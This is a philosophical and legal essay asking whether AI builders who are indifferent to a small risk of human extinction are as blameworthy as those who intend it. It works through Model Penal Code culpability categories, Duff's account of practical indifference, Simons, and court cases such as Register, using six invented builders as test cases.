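# Practical Indifference to Humanity's Survival: Is It as Blameworthy as Intending Its End?

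## The question and the terms it needs

A person who helps to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may think that the work could end humanity, not want it to, and still do nothing to make that less likely. Criminal lawyers and moral philosophers have long discussed similar cases with far fewer lives at stake, and many call the fault indifference. They disagree about whether indifference is more than ordinary risk-taking, and about how it compares with wanting the harm.

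Practical indifference is a lack of proper concern for other people's interests that shows in what a person does or fails to notice, whatever the person feels. Someone who lies awake worrying but changes nothing can be indifferent in this sense. The idea draws heavily on the work of the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who looks for indifference in actions, not feelings. Here, a builder is anyone whose decisions help create AI that could replace humanity. The blame in question is that of individual people, not the companies that employ them.

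### Replacement

Replacement means that AI systems take humanity's place without people's consent, and that the human species dies out or ceases to matter.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction in its strict biological sense as the condition in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. The collapse of civilization would not be enough, because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt after governments and markets had failed. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would therefore need some further mechanism to kill the survivors.

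In a 2023 essay for Salon, Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on human extinction, distinguished terminal extinction, in which humanity dies out forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Replacement by AI systems that kills everyone is terminal but not final, because the AI systems carry on. Some people think having such successors makes replacement acceptable, or even good. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes "AI successionists" who oppose human torment and destruction but are open to digital species taking over from humanity as we know it. The paper also mentions more extreme positions, including a 2015 attempt to found a religion, Way of the Future, around the worship of an AI godhead.

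It is easier to compare how blameworthy indifference to humanity's survival and intending its end are in the case where everyone dies and AI systems remain. A world in which people live on but no longer matter would raise other difficulties.

### Four states of mind

Most American discussion of guilty minds starts from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its drafters wanted legislatures to replace old terms such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, with four defined ones. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists them from most to least culpable as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

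A person acts with purpose towards a result when causing it is the person's "conscious object". The criminal law scholar Kenneth Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, gives the example of a co-worker who questions your ability in front of others to upset you. Purpose covers means as well as ends. An arsonist who burns down a house to kill the person asleep inside and collect the life insurance acts with the purpose of killing, even if she regrets having to do it. A person can also act with purpose when success is unlikely. Someone who shoots at a victim from a great distance, because no better chance will come, acts with the purpose of killing even though they expect to miss.

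A person acts with knowledge of a result when they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. A co-worker upsets you knowingly if they write a harsh review of your work for some other purpose but are sure that it will distress you. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the more serious example of a child rights advocate who blows up a factory that uses child labour. She is practically certain that the night guard will die, though she would prefer not to hurt him.

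Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where the disregard is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Simons's example is a cyclist who rides very fast on a path he shares with pedestrians, aware that he may hit one.

A negligent person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it, and failing to notice it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. For example, a babysitter who never checks on the baby, and so doesn't know it is in danger, is negligent.

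The discussion below relies on a 5% risk, so we need to ask whether 5% is "substantial". The drafters never fixed a number. Simons (2003), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, finds two ways to read the requirement. On the first, a single threshold applies to every kind of harm, and he uses 5% as an illustration. On the second, the threshold varies with the gravity of the harm and the weakness of the excuse, so a 1% risk of death might count as substantial while a risk of mere injury might have to reach 10%. The Colorado Supreme Court took a view of the second kind in *People v. Hall* (2000). It gave the example of a man who points a revolver with one bullet in it at somebody's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is no more than one in six, but the risk is substantial because a life is at stake. A 5% risk of everyone's death meets Simons's illustrative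 threshold on the first reading and easily counts as substantial on the second.

### What the categories leave out

Apart from purpose, all of these states of mind depend on what a person believed, or should have believed. This is Simons's main complaint about the ranking in the 2014 paper. Suppose two cyclists on the shared path both think they have the same small chance of hitting somebody. One rings his bell and watches the bends, while the other does not bother because he thinks pedestrians are not his problem. A juror who learns only what each man believed about the risk cannot tell how much he cared about the pedestrians.

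Ranking blame by what people believed about the risk sometimes seems to give the wrong order. In one of Simons's examples, a manufacturer studies the dangers of a design thoroughly and concludes, wrongly, that the benefits slightly outweigh them. Another manufacturer does no research because it wants to rush the product to market. The first knew more about the risk, yet Simons judges the second more culpable. In the 2003 article, he raises the same doubt about two babysitters. One never checks on the baby and is merely negligent. The other knowingly leaves a baby on a bed for a minute while she helps another child, and is reckless. Simons asks whether the first is really less to blame.

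There is some evidence that ordinary people have trouble with a ranking by belief. Simons reports an experiment in which Francis Shen and his co-authors asked subjects to sort short factual scenarios into the *Model Penal Code*'s categories and choose a punishment for each. The subjects reliably told purpose from knowledge and recklessness from negligence, but not knowledge from recklessness, which differ only in how likely the person thought the harm was. Simons suggests that people do not see why a higher estimate of the risk should settle how bad somebody is, though he grants that the reasons are unclear. The result does not show that the subjects were judging by care instead.

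The gap is less clean than this suggests, because recklessness requires that a person "disregards" a risk, and disregard is partly a matter of attitude. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about criminal threats, the majority wrote that recklessness involves "insufficient concern with risk, rather than awareness of impending harm". Some courts have read "disregards" literally. New York's highest court held in 1999 that an employer was not guilty of reckless endangerment over a dangerous pressurized water pipe, because the defendants had consulted city officials and warned their workers. The judges reasoned that people who take steps to avert a risk have not disregarded it.

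So legal recklessness does depend partly on care, but only on whether it falls below a threshold. A person whose concern fell just short of what was due and a person who had none at all are both reckless. The drafters seem to have seen this problem when they came to murder, since they added a form of recklessness that shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Simons takes that departure from their own four terms as a sign of a real difficulty with the ranking.

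### Blame and wrongness

Blame between people is a response to a moral agent on the basis of something objectionable in the agent's actions, attitudes or character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) distinguishes this from the causal sense in which a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour. Philosophers disagree about whether the response is fundamentally a judgement, an emotion such as resentment, a change in the relationship or a kind of protest. Here it is enough to ask how much blame a person deserves, which lawyers and philosophers call culpability.

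How much blame a person deserves is separate from how wrong the act was. In *What Is an Excuse?*, Erin Kelly (2018) compares a thief who is desperate for money to treat a sick child with one who steals for fun or to buy video games. Many people would say that the desperate thief is less to blame, though both acts are thefts. On Kelly's account, an act is wrong when nobody could justify it to the people it harms, while the limits of blame depend on what is fair to the wrongdoer.

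P. F. Strawson and R. Jay Wallace, whose view Kelly opposes, separate the two less sharply. They hold that an excuse shows that there was no ill will or disregard behind the act, so the wrong was only apparent. Kelly answers with cases like the parent under strain who yells at her child, or the soldier who shoots a civilian on orders. These people act wrongly, and for reasons we can criticize, but we may still blame them less. The dispute matters little for an indifferent builder, who cannot show that disregard was absent and so has no excuse on the Strawsonian view.

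The question of indifference is therefore about blame, not about whether building advanced AI is permissible. Simons treats crimes the same way. He takes conduct that is already unjustified and asks what makes the person who did it more or less culpable. He says moral philosophers have worked much harder on whether people are blameworthy than on how blameworthy they are. A reader who thinks building such systems is permissible can read the comparison as an account of the blame that would be due if it were not.

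Blame for an act is also distinct from blame for an attitude that did not affect the act. Simons imagines that his son, driving to school in a hurry, accidentally runs over the neighbour's cat, finds the mangled body amusing and posts a picture of it on Facebook. He would rightly reproach the boy far more for the amusement than for the accident. But the amusement came afterwards and does not make the driving any worse.

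### Six builders

The comparison is easier to keep consistent with six invented people who all contribute in the same way to the same AI system. As designed, the system has a 5% chance of killing everyone and leaving AI in humanity's place. Each of the six has the authority to order a precaution that costs $1 billion and would cut the chance to 4%. It is best to imagine each as the only person with that choice.

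Ana wants replacement to happen and works on the system to bring it about. Ben knows the 5% figure and does not want anyone to die, but he gives the danger no weight in his decisions and does not take the precaution. Cho also knows the figure, regrets it, and pays the billion. Dev sincerely sees no risk. Eli does not know the figure either, but only because he does not care and so never thought to ask. Fay knows the figure and would welcome replacement, but she works for the same ordinary reasons as Ben, and her hope plays no part in her choices.

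| Builder | Knows the 5% figure | Orders the precaution | Nearest standard category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Purpose |
| Ben | Yes | No | Recklessness |
| Cho | Yes | Yes (risk falls to 4%) | Recklessness, unless her efforts mean that she did not "disregard" the risk |
| Dev | No | No | Negligence, if he should have seen the risk; otherwise none |
| Eli | No | No | Negligence |
| Fay | Yes | No | Recklessness |

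Nobody here acts with knowledge, since 5% is nowhere near practical certainty. Ana still acts with purpose, like the marksman who expects to miss.

The last column is hard to accept as a ranking of blame. On a strict reading, Ben, who gives the danger no weight, is in the same category as Cho, who has spent $1 billion to reduce it. Eli ranks below them both because he does not care enough to find out. It is also unclear whether the New York judges' reasoning would move Cho out of that category, because she knows that a 4% risk remains and goes ahead.

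The first question is whether Ben's indifference is a distinct fault or just recklessness. The second is whether Ben, who would rather nobody died, deserves as much blame as Ana, who is trying to end humanity. Whether any real AI developer resembles one of the six is a later question, which depends on evidence about what developers have said and done.

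## Defining indifference by what an action shows

Ben knows that his system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and he gives the danger no weight. Whether that makes his fault something other than recklessness depends on what indifference is. People use the word in at least three senses, and only one describes Ben.

### Three senses of the word

One sense of indifference is having no preference. Simons mentions people who do not mind whether they watch television or go for a walk, or whether Romney or Obama becomes president. He points out that their attitudes are evenly balanced, and that a balance either exists or does not, so it cannot be "extreme" or "mild". The phrase "extreme indifference to the value of human life" in the *Model Penal Code* must therefore mean something else. Ben is not indifferent in the sense of having no preference, because he would prefer that nobody died.

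Indifference can also mean having no feeling, or callousness. This does come in degrees, so the word "extreme" does not rule it out. Simons sets it aside because he thinks the criminal law should punish people for what they do and choose, not for how they feel while doing it. Mr Spock, the mostly unemotional character in *Star Trek*, would not deserve a heavier punishment than anyone else for the same unjustified act. Later feelings don't count either. In one American case, a defendant fatally wounded somebody in a game of Russian roulette, and a dissenting judge argued that his remorse undercut a finding of extreme indifference. Simons sides with the majority, who rejected the argument, since a person can feel remorse afterwards despite having cared very little at the time.

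Taking pleasure in cruelty is a harder case. Massachusetts jurors deciding whether a murder was extremely cruel may consider whether the killer enjoyed the victim's suffering. Simons imagines a man who is surprised to find himself enjoying a brutal killing as he commits it, but who acts no differently as a result. Simons doubts that the man's enjoyment justifies a much longer sentence, though he grants that the man could have stopped once he noticed the enjoyment.

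The remaining sense of indifference is giving other people's interests too little weight. On Simons's rough definition, which Ben fits, an indifferent person does not want the harm but cares very little whether he causes it, or cares less than he should. This also comes in degrees. Someone is extremely indifferent if a very serious harm to others counts for almost nothing when he decides what to do, and mildly indifferent if it counts for a lot but not quite enough. Simons suggests calling this "culpable indifference" to avoid confusing it with having no preference.

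We can't directly observe how much weight a person gives to something, so we have to infer it from their conduct. Duff tries to explain how.

### Fault as choice and fault as attitude

Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), begins with a person who does something that he knows will injure somebody, although the injury is not his aim. Almost everyone holds him responsible for it, and Duff gives two explanations. The first is that he chose to go ahead, knowing that it was up to him whether the injury happened. The second is the attitude he showed by going ahead. He was quite ready to accept the injury to get what he wanted, and so was indifferent to the victim's interests.

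Both explanations work for a person who knows what will happen, but they lead to different conclusions about someone who creates a risk without noticing it. Nobody can choose to take a risk they do not know about, so if fault depends on choice, an unnoticed risk involves negligence at worst. If fault can depend on attitude, it makes sense to ask what the failure to notice shows about the person's attitude.

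"Orthodox subjectivism" is Duff's name for the view that serious criminal liability requires choice. The English courts seemed to have adopted it by the end of the 1970s, and it neatly explains the usual ranking of intention, recklessness and negligence. An intentional wrongdoer chooses to cause harm, a reckless one chooses to risk it, and a negligent one fails to make a choice that she should have made. Defenders of the view argue that the criminal law should deal with actions, not thoughts, and that action begins with choice. They add that people have little control over what they feel.

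Duff illustrates the view with a man who sets fire to a hotel. If he realizes he is endangering the guests, he is reckless, however bad he feels about it. If he does not realize it, his lack of feeling for them cannot make him reckless.

Orthodox subjectivists judge a defendant on the facts as he believed them to be, but they do not use his own values to judge which risks were reasonable. A man who thinks it reasonable to attack somebody for taking his parking space has no defence. Likewise, it would not help Ben to say that he sincerely thought a 5% chance of everyone's death was worth taking.

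### Awareness is not a passing thought

Duff's argument against the choice view starts with what it means to be aware of a risk. In *Caldwell*, an English case about an arsonist, Lord Diplock worried that a jury would need "a meticulous analysis" of the thoughts that had passed through a defendant's mind to decide whether he was aware of a risk. Duff thinks awareness does not consist in such thoughts. Having the thought "this might kill someone" is not enough, because the thought could be idle. It is not necessary either, since a competent driver is aware of the state of the road without silently commenting on it.

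Two drivers can both know in general that sharp bends are dangerous, while only one of them is aware of the danger of the bend ahead. Duff calls the general knowledge latent when it plays no part in what the driver is doing, and actual when she uses it, for example by slowing down. We can tell whether a driver is aware from what she does, what she would say if asked, and whether the result surprises her. If someone had asked Caldwell whether he realized that his fire might kill people, "Of course I do" would have shown that he was aware of the risk, and "Good heavens, I didn't notice that" would have shown that he was not.

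Duff then treats indifference in the same way, as a "practical attitude" that an action displays rather than a feeling that accompanies it. This also answers the complaint that the law should not punish people for their feelings. Someone who is unmoved by a neighbour's misfortunes has done nothing that concerns the law. His indifference becomes relevant when he acts in a way that threatens the neighbour's interests, just as an intention becomes relevant when he acts on it.

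### The robber and the bridegroom

Duff's main legal example is *Miller and Denovan*. Two young men committed a violent robbery in Scotland, and Miller killed the victim by hitting him on the head with a piece of wood. The court convicted Miller of murder, since Scots law treats "wicked recklessness" as sufficient for murder whether or not the killer saw the danger. If Miller did not realize that the blow might kill, Duff thinks he must have cared nothing for the victim's life. The danger of death in such an attack is so obvious that overlooking it is itself a way of being indifferent to the victim. Duff sees no significant moral difference between a robber who notices the danger and one who does not.

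In Duff's other example, a man misses his wedding and explains to his former bride that he was in the pub with his friends and forgot. An orthodox subjectivist would have to accept that this makes his fault much less serious, because he did not knowingly leave her waiting. Duff thinks the bride would be right to be unimpressed, because no emergency distracted the man and he could not have forgotten if he had cared about her at all.

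The example works because it is hard to think of a reason other than indifference for forgetting one's own wedding on the day. Most oversights have other plausible explanations, since people sometimes forget things that matter a great deal to them. The inference from "he did not notice" to "he did not care" is therefore only as strong as the case against those explanations.

Duff applies the same reasoning to false beliefs. In *Morgan*, men charged with rape said they had believed the victim's husband, who told them she would only pretend to resist. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a sincere belief in consent is a defence even if it is unreasonable. Duff disagrees because he thinks a man who takes a husband's word over a woman's visible refusal treats her consent as unimportant, much like a man who realizes she may be refusing and carries on. For Duff, a belief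 that a detached observer might have found plausible is still unreasonable if it was improper to act on it. On this account, Dev's sincere belief that his system is safe would not automatically clear him of indifference.

### Oversights that do not show indifference

Duff does not treat every oversight as indifference. In *Caldwell*, the House of Lords ruled that a person is reckless if he creates an obvious risk and either gives it no thought or recognizes it and goes ahead. A later court applied the rule in *Elliott v C* to a 14-year-old girl of limited intelligence who destroyed a shed by lighting a fire in it. The judges reluctantly held that it did not matter whether she would have seen the risk if she had thought about it. Duff objects that a person who could not have seen the danger shows no indifference by missing it.

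Duff considers asking instead whether the defendant herself would have seen the risk if she had stopped to think, but finds this test still too broad. A sailor called Faulkner went into his ship's spirit room to steal rum and lit a match to see. The spirits caught fire and the ship burned. Anyone who thought for a moment would have seen the danger, including Faulkner, but he may have been too intent on the theft to think. Duff calls this gross negligence. The fire also endangered Faulkner's own life, which helps his case because he was presumably not indifferent to that.

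Caldwell set his fire out of revenge, wanting to damage property, not to hurt anyone. Damaging property does not inherently involve a risk of death, as a savage beating does, so the fire does not by itself show what he thought of other people's lives. Duff says we can't be confident that Caldwell noticed the risk or that, if he didn't, indifference was the reason. He leaves open what difference Caldwell's drunkenness makes.

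On this account, Miller's conduct shows indifference to the particular person he endangered, while Faulkner was only careless about what he was doing. Duff admits that the distinction is partly one of degree. To apply it, he wants juries to ask why the defendant failed to notice the risk, and whether anything other than not caring explains the failure. A distracted parent may miss the sudden onset of a child's illness without being indifferent. But if the illness was obvious and prolonged, the most likely explanation is that the parent did not care. The House of Lords had said something similar in *Sheppard*, a child neglect case, where Lord Diplock treated a parent's ignorance as no excuse if it came from "not caring whether his child's health was at risk".

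Duff's final test covers conscious risks, unnoticed risks and unreasonable beliefs. The test is whether the person's conduct displayed "a seriously culpable practical indifference" to the interests it threatened. He expects it to give the same results as the standard definition in many cases. But under his test, awareness of the risk is not necessary for recklessness, and it may not be sufficient. Duff describes a man who throws debris off a roof, knowing there is a small chance that someone is below. The man knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, but Duff thinks he is closer to a careless person than to someone who injures people intentionally.

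One weakness of the test is that it uses the words "seriously culpable" without specifying how much indifference is serious. It locates the fault in what the conduct shows about the person's concern for others, but someone who disagreed with Duff about the man on the roof could accept the test and reach the opposite answer.

### Can a person be indifferent to an unnoticed risk?

Orthodox subjectivists usually object that a person can be indifferent to a risk only if he knows it exists. Duff replies that what people notice depends on what they care about, so failing to notice something can show that they do not care about it. Indifference to a risk is also different from indifference to the people at risk. The bridegroom in the pub has no attitude to missing his wedding, because it has not occurred to him that he is missing it, but he does have an attitude to the bride.

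Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan raise a different objection in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), a book that tries to rebuild criminal law around conscious choice. They argue that a person who is unaware of a risk has no control over whether it comes to mind, and so cannot deserve punishment for ignoring it. In one of their examples, Sam and Ruth put their small child in the bath, leave the water running, and go downstairs to greet dinner guests who could help their careers. They know that the child will be in danger if they don't come back, and correctly believe that they have plenty of time. Then they become so absorbed in making a good impression that they forget. Alexander and Ferzan conclude that Sam and Ruth are not criminally culpable, because once they had forgotten the danger, they had no power to bring it back to mind.

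In *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, his 2010 review of the book, Simons says most observers would see the case as a strong counterexample to the theory. He thinks we should compare the defendant with a reasonable person who has the same beliefs but also has the powers of attention, inference and self-control that a community can fairly expect. A man who pays no attention to whether a woman welcomes his advances at least knows he is making them, and that should prompt him to find out.

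He also doubts that Alexander and Ferzan can distinguish awareness from inattention. On their view, a driver who runs a red light with a vague sense that it is dangerous is aware of the specific risks, because she could name them if she thought for a second. But a driver who looks away from the road to change a CD could name the risks just as quickly, and they would call him merely negligent.

The argument from control has some force for Sam and Ruth, who had the danger in mind and then forgot it. It has much less force for Eli. He never had the danger in mind, but unlike someone who forgets during a busy half hour, he could ask on any day he works on the system whether it is safe.

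### Accepting a risk

Duff (2019), in *Two Models of Criminal Fault*, revised his scheme by drawing on the German legal category of *dolus eventualis*, which covers a person who foresees a possible harm and accepts it. He argues that the standard definition of recklessness is too broad because it covers people with different faults. One of his invented characters, Beryl, takes a risk believing that the harm probably won't happen and hoping that it won't. Another, Alan, does not care whether it happens. Duff suggests that "advertent negligence" may be a better name for Beryl's fault.

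On the revised view, a reckless person endorses the risk, or accepts it as worth taking for the sake of what he is trying to do. A merely negligent person has not accepted the risk. She does not notice it, and finding out about it pains her. Duff still thinks some people unaware of a risk count as reckless. His example is again the violent attacker, who gives the victim's life so little weight in his reasoning that he could easily overlook the risk to it.

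Greenberg, in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, argues that this last claim does not make sense. An action's riskiness is a reason against it, and a person who accepts the risk as worth taking is responding to that reason, though badly. But a person can respond to a reason only if he is aware of the fact behind it. If you are hammering and might break through your neighbour's wall, and you stop because the doorbell rings, you have not stopped because of the danger to the wall. You could stop for that reason only if you knew about the danger. Greenberg concludes that nobody can accept a risk he has not noticed.

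Greenberg agrees with Duff that awareness need not be a conscious thought, and he does not rely on the view of the mind that Duff attacked. He gives the example of a driver who changes gear before a roundabout without telling herself to, and uses "awareness" to mean a standing state, like knowing what time a train leaves. He rejects Ferzan's stricter view that recklessness requires a conscious choice.

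He also thinks that Duff confuses not caring enough about someone with accepting a particular harm to them. If a man tells an embarrassing story about his partner in front of friends and does not notice her discomfort, this may well show that he does not care enough about her comfort in general, but not that he accepted her discomfort that evening. Duff's examples of unaware attackers support only the claim about not caring enough.

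This seems right, and it is an objection to the language of acceptance that Duff adopted in 2019. It is a much weaker objection to practical indifference, which needs only the claim that Greenberg grants. Another reason to prefer the older idea comes from a note to *Two Models of Criminal Fault*, where Duff says that a sufficiently indifferent person may not see a harm as a price at all, because he does not see it as counting against what he is doing. Ben is like this, since he never weighed the 5% chance of everyone's death and so could not have accepted it as a price.

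Greenberg has a further argument against using practical indifference to separate recklessness from negligence. He accepts that inattention is clearly less serious than indifference in some cases, but he thinks other factors explain why. The girl in *Elliott v C* may have been unable to pay enough attention, and only property was at stake. When a life is at stake and the person is able to pay attention, Greenberg sees no real difference between not doing so and being indifferent.

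The bath case suggests otherwise. Suppose a neighbour is looking after the child instead, and he doesn't go back upstairs because he doesn't much mind what happens to a child who isn't his. Most people would blame him a good deal more than Sam and Ruth. He is as able to check as they are, and the child's life is equally at stake, so the difference in blame seems to lie in how little he cares.

Even so, Greenberg has a good explanation of why awareness matters. A person who knows about a risk already has what he needs to respond to it, while a person who should have known but didn't would first have had to find out. A martial artist who knows he might break a window while showing off to his friends has an opportunity to hold back. A woman who doesn't see that the tree she is felling will hit her neighbour's window lacks that opportunity. She is still to blame if she should have seen it, but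 other things being equal, the person who knew is more to blame because he passed up an extra opportunity.

### One fault or several features

Alexander and Ferzan also reject indifference as a separate fault, because they think every crime is a way of showing insufficient concern for other people's interests. As Simons explains their theory, culpability depends on how likely the person believes the harm to be and on his reasons for risking it. Those reasons range from evil, through trivial and decent, to weighty enough to justify the act. Knowledge is recklessness with the perceived probability near its maximum. Purpose is recklessness with an especially bad reason, since wanting someone dead is usually among the worst reasons for endangering them. Alexander and Ferzan also hold that results do not affect culpability, so a builder who imposed an unjustified risk of extinction would be just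 as culpable if the system turned out to be harmless.

Simons shows that the phrase "insufficient concern" mostly does not refer to how much a person cares, though it sounds as if it does. In an example from Alexander and Ferzan, Darla plays Russian roulette with Abe, whom she is very fond of, and kills him. She may be devastated, but they still say that her choice shows culpable indifference to human life, because she had no good enough reason to take the risk. Used this way, "insufficient concern" is only a label for the result of comparing risks with reasons.

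Alexander and Ferzan do not always stick to this. They say that when two people take the same risk for the same reasons, the one who had longer to reflect shows less concern for the victim. Concern here varies while the risks and reasons stay fixed, and Simons takes this as a sign that their two variables leave something out.

Simons thinks that no single quantity can capture indifference. One such measure would be how far the value a person sets on an innocent life falls short of the very high value a decent person sets on it. His counterexample is a man who beats and tortures a victim for pleasure and wants to keep him alive so that the pleasure lasts, but the victim dies. In a narrow sense, the torturer valued the victim's life more than most murderers do, but he is at least as blameworthy as many of them. The explanation has to include the malice of what he was trying to do.

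Simons therefore makes the judgement depend on features such as the person's aims, the alternatives reasonably open to him, the facts he could reasonably have found out, his social role, and his relationship to the people affected. He quotes Holly Smith, who describes indifference as "a reprehensible configuration of desires and aversions". A strong concern for your own welfare is not wrong if an equally strong aversion to harming others keeps it in check.

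This approach is vague. Simons does not say how the features combine, and he admits that the legal category of extreme indifference can be applied inconsistently. This is a serious problem for a judge who has to set the length of a prison sentence. It matters less for moral blame, which does not have to be measured on one scale. Simons notes, for example, that a friend's lie and a friend's careless misstatement may call for quite different responses.

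### Quality of will

Philosophers writing about blame outside the courts have tended to focus on attitudes. For P. F. Strawson, resentment responds to the attitude towards us that we see in what other people do. If a man treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of malice or because he did not care that you were there, but you would have no reason to resent it. In Strawson's example, either malice or disregard is enough for resentment.

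Nomy Arpaly, a more recent philosopher in this tradition, asks whether the things that matter morally move a person to act. She distinguishes ill will from moral indifference, which is a lack of good will. She thinks people can respond to what matters morally without having correct beliefs about it. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim as a person. Similarly, she thinks a person can deserve blame for failing to respond to what matters, even if they never think about it.

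This approach fits the question about builders well because that question concerns blame, not criminal liability. One objection is that we do not choose what we care about. A defender can answer that we ordinarily resent contempt without first checking whether the contemptuous person chose to be that way. This answer will not convince anyone who thinks blame requires control, and Alexander and Ferzan would be among them.

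Simons also allows blame for attitudes, such as his son's amusement at the dead cat, but he distinguishes this from blame for an act that expresses the attitude. He can imagine someone who is always emotionally detached but always does his duty. Such a person might have a poor character, but he would not be practically indifferent, because his actions would still give other people's interests their due.

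### What follows for Ben and Eli

The accounts agree more about Ben, who knows the 5% figure, than about Eli, who has never asked because he does not care.

| Account | Ben | Eli | Is indifference a fault of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox subjectivism | Reckless | Negligent at most | No. Choice is what counts |
| Duff (1990) | Reckless | Reckless too, if not caring explains his ignorance | Yes. It is what makes risk-taking reckless |
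| *Two Models of Criminal Fault* | Reckless if he accepts the risk, but possibly only "advertent negligence" | Reckless if his ignorance shows the same acceptance | Partly. Acceptance of the risk does most of the work |
| Greenberg | Reckless | Negligent, but possibly very blameworthy | No. Awareness separates the categories |
| Alexander and Ferzan | Culpable, unless his reasons justify the risk | Not culpable | No. All culpability is insufficient concern |
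| Simons | Reckless, with a feature that makes it worse | Negligent, but possibly as blameworthy as a reckless person | Yes, as one that aggravates others |
| Quality of will | Blameworthy for disregard | Blameworthy for the same disregard | Yes. It differs from ill will |

Ben is hard to classify in the 2019 scheme because he resembles Beryl. Ben thinks the disaster probably won't happen and hopes it won't, but his hope has no effect on what he does. Since he gives the danger no weight, he would presumably have gone ahead at a 20% risk as well, which puts him closer to Alan.

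On Alexander and Ferzan's formula, Ben is already worse than Cho, who paid for the precaution, because Ben exposes everyone to an extra percentage point of risk to save $1 billion. They have more trouble with a builder who knows the figure, spends weeks working out whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and wrongly decides that it would. If Ben also knows about the other uses of the money, he and the builder perceive the same risk and have the same reasons available, but only the builder asked how much the lives at stake should count. Ben seems more to blame, and if he is, his indifference is a fault in addition to the risk he knowingly took.

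On any account that requires awareness, the less Eli cares about other people, the less likely he is to ask about the danger, and so the less blame he attracts. It is hard to believe that not caring could protect him from blame. He knows that he is helping to build a very powerful AI system. Whether that should have prompted him to ask depends on what he had heard about such systems, and a builder who had never come across the worry might look more like Faulkner than Miller. But Eli's ignorance comes from not caring, and on Duff's 1990 test that makes him reckless.

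Ben still had an opportunity that Eli lacked, because he knew the figure and only had to act on it. Greenberg's argument therefore gives us a reason to blame Ben somewhat more. How much more depends on what Eli would have done with the figure. If Eli would have ignored it too, both men have the same lack of concern for everyone else's lives, and Ben's knowledge adds only a little to the blame he deserves.

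## How courts and criminal codes have graded indifference

Unlike a philosopher, a court has to decide how much worse Ben is for not caring, because it must choose between murder and a lesser crime such as manslaughter, and that choice may change his sentence by many years. Several legal systems have made indifference part of the decision, but they disagree about how to identify it.

### Extreme indifference in the Model Penal Code

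In older English and American law, murder required "malice aforethought". Open Casebook's *Homicide* describes how judges kept broadening the phrase until it covered several states of mind and had little to do with the ordinary sense of either word. The first was intent to kill, which included knowing that somebody would die, even without wanting the death. Another was a "depraved heart", meaning a gross disregard for life.

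Under section 210.2 of the *Model Penal Code*, which Open Casebook reprints, a killing is murder if the killer acts purposely or knowingly, or "recklessly under circumstances manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life". Other reckless killings are manslaughter. The section also presumes extreme indifference when somebody dies during certain serious crimes.

The drafters' official commentary explains why they rank the reckless killer with the purposeful one. They reason that purpose and knowledge matter because a person who kills with either has normally demonstrated extreme indifference to life, so a reckless killing that demonstrates similar indifference belongs in the same category. Their examples are firing into a crowd or a car, and shooting somebody in a game of Russian roulette. In a passage quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Depraved Heart Murder* (2015), the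 drafters say that they cannot clarify further how extreme the recklessness must be, and they leave juries to identify the recklessness that "can fairly be assimilated to purpose or knowledge".

On this reasoning, indifference is the fault all murderers share, and wanting someone dead is one way of showing it. That is a good reason to put the worst reckless killers in the same category as intentional ones. It does not prove they are equally to blame, since killings within one category can still deserve different sentences.

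The phrase also leaves judges a lot of room for interpretation. The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Jefferson* describes an earlier Colorado case, *Marcy*, in which the judges reasoned that anything worse than recklessness but short of intent must be knowledge, and so concluded that a person shows extreme indifference only if he is practically certain that he will cause a death. On that reading, Ben could not show extreme indifference however little he cared, because he thinks the chance of disaster is only 5%.

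### New York measures the risk

New York's version of the offence applies to a person who kills by recklessly creating a grave risk of death "under circumstances evincing a depraved indifference to human life". The New York Court of Appeals' decision in *People v. Register* (1983) was the leading case on the meaning of that phrase for more than twenty years.

In January 1977, Bruce Register spent a day drinking heavily with a friend, then went with him to a bar in Rochester, carrying a loaded pistol. After midnight the friend got into an argument. Register shot at the other man, hit somebody who was trying to stop the fight, then stepped forward and shot his target in the stomach. As customers ran for the doors, an acquaintance named Marvin Lindsey walked past, and Register shot him dead for no apparent reason. The jury acquitted Register of intentional murder but convicted him of murder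 by depraved indifference.

Register's lawyers argued that the jurors should have considered whether he was too drunk to be depravedly indifferent. By four votes to three, the judges held that depraved indifference was not a state of mind. The only mental element was recklessness, and under New York law a person who misses a risk solely because he got drunk still counts as reckless. The setting and the size of the risk raised manslaughter to murder, and the risk had to be "grave" and not just "substantial". The jury had to assess how dangerous the conduct was to decide whether it was as blameworthy as intentional murder.

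Judge Jasen, dissenting in *People v. Register* (Syfert's database copy), pointed out that New York's 1829 statute had used the phrase "a depraved mind", and that the commission behind the modern wording had described the new wording as substantially a restatement. He thought the legislature still meant a mental state worse than recklessness but not as bad as intent.

A test based on the size of the risk works poorly for the six builders. If Cho's system killed people, she would have imposed a 4% risk on them after spending $1 billion to reduce it. Ben would have imposed a 5% risk after doing nothing. It is unclear whether either risk would count as grave, but the test would treat the two builders alike unless its threshold fell between 4% and 5%. A person who cared about the victims, and acted on that concern, can therefore be guilty of murder under this test.

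The ruling also led prosecutors to begin charging the same shooting as both intentional murder and depraved indifference murder, so that jurors who doubted the intent could still convict. In *People v Sanchez* (2002), the court upheld the depraved indifference murder conviction of a man who had shot a former friend at point-blank range after an argument.

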